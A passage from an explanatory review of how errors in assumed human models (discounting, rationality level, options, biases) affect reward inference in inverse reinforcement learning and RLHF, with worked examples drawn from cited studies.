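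Skalse and Abate's example is a grid that wraps around at its edges. When the grid is slippery, a move goes in the chosen direction or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals, with equal probability. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for any step to the right, including diagonally, and −1 for any step to the left. Another gets −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Neither gets anything for a step straight up or down.

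On the slippery grid, trying to go right is worth (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 to the first person and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 to the second. Every other move is also worth the same to both, so they behave identically. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first person wants to go right and the second wants to go left. A learner that watched them on the slippery grid but assumed it wasn't slippery would infer the wrong rewards for at least one of them. If people slipped only 1% of the time, the second person's diagonal rewards would have to be 199 and −199 for the two to behave identically.

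### People who do not discount exponentially

The standard models all assume exponential discounting, but there is considerable evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. A hyperbolic discounter weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), for some constant k. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study how much a learner with a correct model of such a person can infer about their rewards from their behaviour.

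In one example, a person can buy a gym membership (utility −1), then exercise (−16), and later receive a benefit (+30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A *resolute* person exercises anyway. A *naïve* person buys the membership and then goes home, while a *sophisticated* person foresees this and doesn't buy it.

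For noisy versions of all three types, Skalse and Abate prove that a person's behaviour generally does not determine what they would do with a different discount function. This holds in almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, as long as the two functions discount the first step of delay differently. For example, someone who just likes buying memberships might get 1 from the purchase, −1 from exercise and no later benefit. A naïve hyperbolic discounter with these rewards values buying at 1 and exercising at −1, the same as one who does benefit later from exercise, so the two people behave identically. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, the person who benefits later should exercise (−16 + 27 = 11), and the one who just likes buying memberships should go home.

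A learner with the correct hyperbolic model therefore cannot infer whether it should help this person get to the gym. Skalse and Abate leave the case of a wrong discount function to future work.

### How much the worst case matters

These negative results rely on a strict standard, because a single pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail. Some of the pairs are also strange, since few people would gain 90 from starting a detour and lose 98 by finishing it, or enjoy walking diagonally but not straight ahead. A learner whose prior made such rewards very unlikely would rarely infer them, and few of the people it observed would have them.

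Skalse and Abate reply that their definitions work for any restricted set of rewards, so one can exclude contrived cases. Restricting the set can also give a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the true reward lies in some set with probability 99%, and the learner chooses from that set whenever a reward in it fits the data. If the model is robust on that set, the inferred reward is within the tolerance at least 99% of the time.

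This answers the objection to the definition, but it does not show that the standard models are robust on any realistic set. Under one restriction that Skalse and Abate consider, only a single step can carry a reward. A wrong discount factor may then be harmless, but only because γ no longer affects which policies are optimal. They describe their work on restricted rewards and priors as preliminary. The gym example also shows that a troublesome pair can be two fairly ordinary people, whom a sensible prior would not exclude.

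Another simplification is that the learner has unlimited data. Finite data would add sampling error, so this simplification does not make the negative results too pessimistic. But all the data come from one environment, and a learner that observed people in several could tell some of the pairs apart. Ann and Ben, for example, would behave differently if the detour took an extra step.

### Why the linear bound still holds

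Hong and colleagues proved that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. This seems to conflict with the results above, partly because the two approaches measure error in the reward differently. When ε is small, the rewards εR and −εR are almost identical in squared distance but as far apart as possible in STARC distance.

The linear bound and the theorems about γ and τ also allow different sets of rewards. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which rules out any two candidate rewards that produce the same behaviour under the learner's model. The theorems depend on such pairs, and they apply when any reward function is possible.

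The case of Ann and Ben illustrates both results. Suppose the learner knows that the direct route is worth 1 and assumes that the first step of the detour carries no reward, so the only unknown is the reward R of the second step. At β = 1 and γ = 0.9, Ann and Ben both have log-odds of 0.8 for taking the detour. The learner assumes γ = 0.95, solves 0.95R − 1 = 0.8 and infers that R is 1.89. Ann's true value is 2, so the small error in γ has caused a small error in the reward, as the linear bound predicts. For Ben, the learner is off by 90 on the first step and by almost 100 on the second. The bound does not apply to Ben because his true reward is not among the candidates, and the learner cannot detect this from his behaviour.

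## Measured effects of particular biases, and attempts to correct for them

Researchers mostly use simulated people to measure how much harm a particular bias does, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the inferred one. Hong and colleagues did this with a single unknown reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared many kinds of bias, using several unknown rewards.

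### The cost of assuming Boltzmann rationality

A rational planner works out the value V of each state by repeating the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ τ(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with the sum over next states s′.

Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by changing one part of this update at a time. Optimists overestimate the probability of good outcomes, which changes τ. Loss-averse people feel losses more strongly than gains, which changes R. Myopic people use a lower γ, or repeat the update only h times and so see only h steps ahead.

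The first test used 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. It measured log loss, which is higher the less probability the learner gives to the true reward function. When the learner knew the person's bias, its loss varied only moderately from one bias to another. Assuming Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 instead raised the loss much more, and the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

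For example, in a small grid with two prizes, a myopic person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearby prize because the other is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality models the person as having considered both, so it infers that the nearby prize is worth at least nearly as much as the distant one.

In the same grid, a known bias can help a learner infer rewards. Suppose the distant prize is worth 4 and the nearby one either 1 or 0. A rational person takes the detour around the hole to the distant prize in both cases, so their route doesn't show which value the nearby prize has. A myopic person who sees five steps ahead goes for the nearby prize if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. A learner that models the myopia can therefore tell the two cases apart.

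Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly whatever their reward, so the learner learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which halved the learner's log loss.

A learner that knew the type of bias often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. This is encouraging, but the list of 64 candidate reward functions leaves out most of those that make Skalse and Abate's worst cases possible.

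Some of the harm may also come from the choice of β = 10. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it when there is little data. Suppose a person picks an option worth 1 less than the best one. Under the true reward, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of at most 0.37, but one that assumes β = 10 gives it less than 0.00005, so a single mistake is enough to make the second learner nearly rule out the true reward.

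Ghosal and colleagues therefore fitted β to behaviour in tasks where the learner already knew the reward. Compared with assuming β = 1, this improved the inferred rewards for myopic people but not for optimists. The best β for an optimist varied from one reward function to another, and no reward function could make a Boltzmann model behave like a strong optimist. Even where fitting helped, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

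### Being wrong about a person's options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses a shopping example to introduce errors about which options a person had. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A learner that assumes they also considered a cheaper packet infers that they like flashy packaging.

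Simulated people chose routes through four grids with patches of lava, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. Each type of error was tested in 24 cases and scored by regret, the true reward lost compared with a learner given the person's real options.

| Could the person choose the best option? | The learner's error | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out options the person had | 0.04 |
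| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real set with the assumed one turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, if the person would choose the same option from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average when both orders are equally likely, though individual errors can still do harm.

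To see why the last row is so much worse, suppose a person can reach only two cafés, worth 1 and 2 to them, and picks the better one. A learner that thinks they could also have gone to cafés worth 5 and 6 underrates those two, but still learns that the person prefers the café worth 2 to the one worth 1. If the learner also leaves out the café worth 1, the person seems to have picked the worst of the three, and the learner concludes that they like whatever makes it bad. In one simulation, a person took a long route through lava because their only alternative was slightly worse. The learner compared this route only with shorter ones that crossed less lava, and inferred that the person liked lava and long routes.

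Such reversals were rare. The median regret was zero for every type of error, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the 2.059 average. Because the option sets were random, the averages do not show how often real people would cause this problem. Another test used a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal was better. This bias led to a regret of 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst type of error less likely.

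### Learning the human model from data

If every assumed human model is wrong, one option is to learn the model along with the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to predict a person's policy from a map and a reward function. They then ran the network in reverse to infer rewards from policies. The simulated people were optimal, myopic, overconfident, underconfident or one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, each with and without Boltzmann noise.

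In one version, the network learned from 7,000 policies and the rewards of the people who followed them, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 other policies. An assistant that used the inferred rewards obtained 89.5% of the possible reward on average. It obtained 79.7% with a network trained to imitate Boltzmann-rational people and 67.0% with one trained to imitate optimal people.

The main practical limit was the network's imprecision. For optimal people, an exact planner that correctly assumed optimality obtained 98.1%, while the learned network obtained only 86.9%. The exact planner also beat the learned network for all five kinds of biased people without noise, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to narrow this gap. The exact planner failed badly when people were noisy, obtaining 8.7% for those who were otherwise rational.

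A better network would not remove the need for extra assumptions. In practice, a learner rarely knows for certain what someone wants, so Shah and colleagues also tried a version without known rewards. It started with a network that imitated optimal people, then adjusted the network and the rewards together, which gave 86.4%. Without that starting point, the result fell to 2.6%, yet this version predicted what an optimal person would do in new grids better, at 72% against 64%. It had found a combination of human model and rewards that fitted the behaviour well even though the rewards were useless.

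### Why simplicity cannot separate reward from irrationality

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work for inferring a person's reward function. In their setup, an explanation consists of a human model and a reward function that together give the person's policy. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

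1. Any such explanation is enough to reconstruct the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd explanations are barely more complex than the policy. In one, the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. In another, they rationally maximise a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
3. Every explanation has an opposite of about the same complexity. If a person pursues R with certain biases, someone who wants −R but systematically acts against their own wishes can behave in exactly the same way.
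4. A reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

The first three premises hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. These three alone imply that a learner cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reasonable reward function from its exact opposite, and that no reasonable explanation is much simpler than the absurd ones. The fourth premise, a conjecture, would make a learner prefer an absurd explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions, so the policy alone does not seem to determine them.

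More data would not help, because the problem remains even when the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes it worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which can be reduced by observing behaviour in other environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the usual reply to their theorem, that a learner can make further assumptions about people. People regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often reach the same conclusions. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not derive from behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues assumed, for example, that people are close to optimal, or that we know what they want in some tasks.

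Such assumptions easily rule out the possibility that a person always acts against their own wishes. They are less useful for subtler questions, such as whether someone's impatience is a bias or a value, because the person is fairly sensible either way.

Evidence about how people reach their decisions may help us infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win and think she probably will, based on the cards, or she may want Bob to win and think he has the better hand, based on his confidence. We could tell which from her reasoning, but only if we knew how to interpret its steps.

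### People who are still learning

Another remedy is to build a specific departure from rationality into the human model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* does this for someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying out film genres. It proves different results for each of two assumptions about how the person learns.

One assumption is that the person has *no regret*, meaning that their average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is the one the person took last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's own regret. But the observer cannot infer how good the other actions are, just as they cannot when the person behaves optimally.

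The other assumption is that the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally based on their current estimates, and that these estimates approach the true rewards. The observer can then recover all the rewards, up to an added constant, from how often the person has taken each action so far. With two actions, the estimated difference in reward is the log of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by β.

Suppose a viewer with β = 1 gets a reward 1 higher from thrillers than from comedies, but chooses each equally often for the first 100 films. After that, they pick thrillers 73% of the time. The estimated reward difference is about 0.47 after 200 films, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. The error from the early choices shrinks slowly, and the error bound is weakest when the person rarely takes some of the actions. These results are purely theoretical and assume that the person eventually becomes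 perfectly Boltzmann-rational, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic.

### Biased comparisons in the training of language models

The same problem arises when developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give each response a score r that fits their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model usually assumes the Bradley–Terry rule:

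P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options. Developers usually keep β fixed, which treats every comparison as equally reliable and every mistake as random noise.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, measured how training with a fixed β can affect a language model when annotators' mistakes are systematic. They used a dataset of about 29,000 questions that can trigger biases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and the simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before training on these preferences, and 1.8% of the time after training with β fixed at 1.

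This happens because a 3-to-1 majority gives the biased answer a score advantage of log 3 ≈ 1.1 at β = 1, and a language model trained to maximise the score then chooses that answer almost every time. Other fixed values of β gave similarly poor results, as expected from the theorem that a wrong β changes only the scale of the rewards.

Horter and colleagues instead set β separately for each comparison. A second language model estimates the probability that the preferred answer reflects a bias, and β falls as this estimate rises. If the three biased choices have β = 0.1 and the sound one has β = 0.9, the best-fitting score for the sound answer is about 1.7 higher than for the other answer. With this method, the trained model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time.

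This result depends heavily on how accurately the second model detects each bias. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used some questions with known answers to correct the second model and to choose how sharply β should fall.

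The experiment shows that the standard rule can fail completely when most annotators share a bias, but not how often this happens in practice, since the annotators were simulated. The questions also had correct answers. When people disagree about tone or politics, a model that lowers β for choices it treats as biased may override what they really want, a risk of paternalism that Horter and colleagues acknowledge.

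### Combining several kinds of feedback

With unlimited data from a single source, a wrong β does not change how policies rank in the environment where the learner observed the behaviour. It can change the ranking when the learner combines sources that differ in reliability.

Suppose a person values café A 1 unit more than café B, and café C 2 units more than B. They compare A with B in a careful survey, where β = 2, so the log-odds of choosing A are 2. They choose between B and C on hurried visits, where β = 0.5, so the log-odds of choosing C are 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers that A is 2 units better than B and C only 1 unit better. It therefore ranks A above C, although the person prefers C. Rescaling all the inferred rewards by the same factor cannot correct this, because the difference inferred from the survey must be halved and the difference inferred from the visits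 must be doubled. The same error can happen in RLHF if annotators take more care with some comparisons than with others.

A wrong β also affects which questions the learner asks. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a learner that could ask for demonstrations, comparisons or a signal to stop a robot. A demonstration can convey more than a comparison, but very noisy people are more informative when they choose between just two options. When comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations, the learner needed the correct β mainly to choose its questions. When the learner overestimated β for every kind of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, it needed the correct β mainly to interpret the answers.

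In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β separately for each kind of feedback improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β this way helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

### Making inference tolerate error

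A learner may know roughly how large an error is without knowing what form it takes. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study this situation for errors in the transition function. An expert demonstrates a task in one environment and the learner must perform it in another, as when a self-driving car learns from someone driving a different car. The learner uses the MCE model and looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did.

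If such a policy exists, the mismatch lowers the learner's performance by at most

γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)².

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward, and d is the mismatch, measured as the largest total difference between the two environments' outcome probabilities for any action. The bound concerns how well the learner performs in its own environment, not whether its reward function would be right elsewhere, so it is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a tiny error in τ can lead to a very wrong reward. The bound can also be very loose. If γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and the expert slips 5 percentage points more often than the learner, d is 0.1 and the bound is 9, although total rewards can only range from −10 to 10.

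To reduce the loss, Viano and colleagues add a simulated opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. Suppose the expert always aims for a good state but slips into a bad one 10% of the time, while the learner's environment has no slipping. A standard learner matches how often the expert visits each state, so it chooses the bad state 10% of the time. The robust learner trains with an opponent that takes control 10% of the time. The opponent's moves account for the visits to the bad state, so the learner's own policy always aims for the good state.

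In grid environments, the standard method performed worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method's performance stayed fairly stable. When the mismatch was small, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because it was too cautious. Its opponent must also have roughly the right strength, and choosing that strength requires an estimate of the mismatch. The robust method assumes that the expert acts optimally in their own environment, so it does not correct for biases such as myopia.
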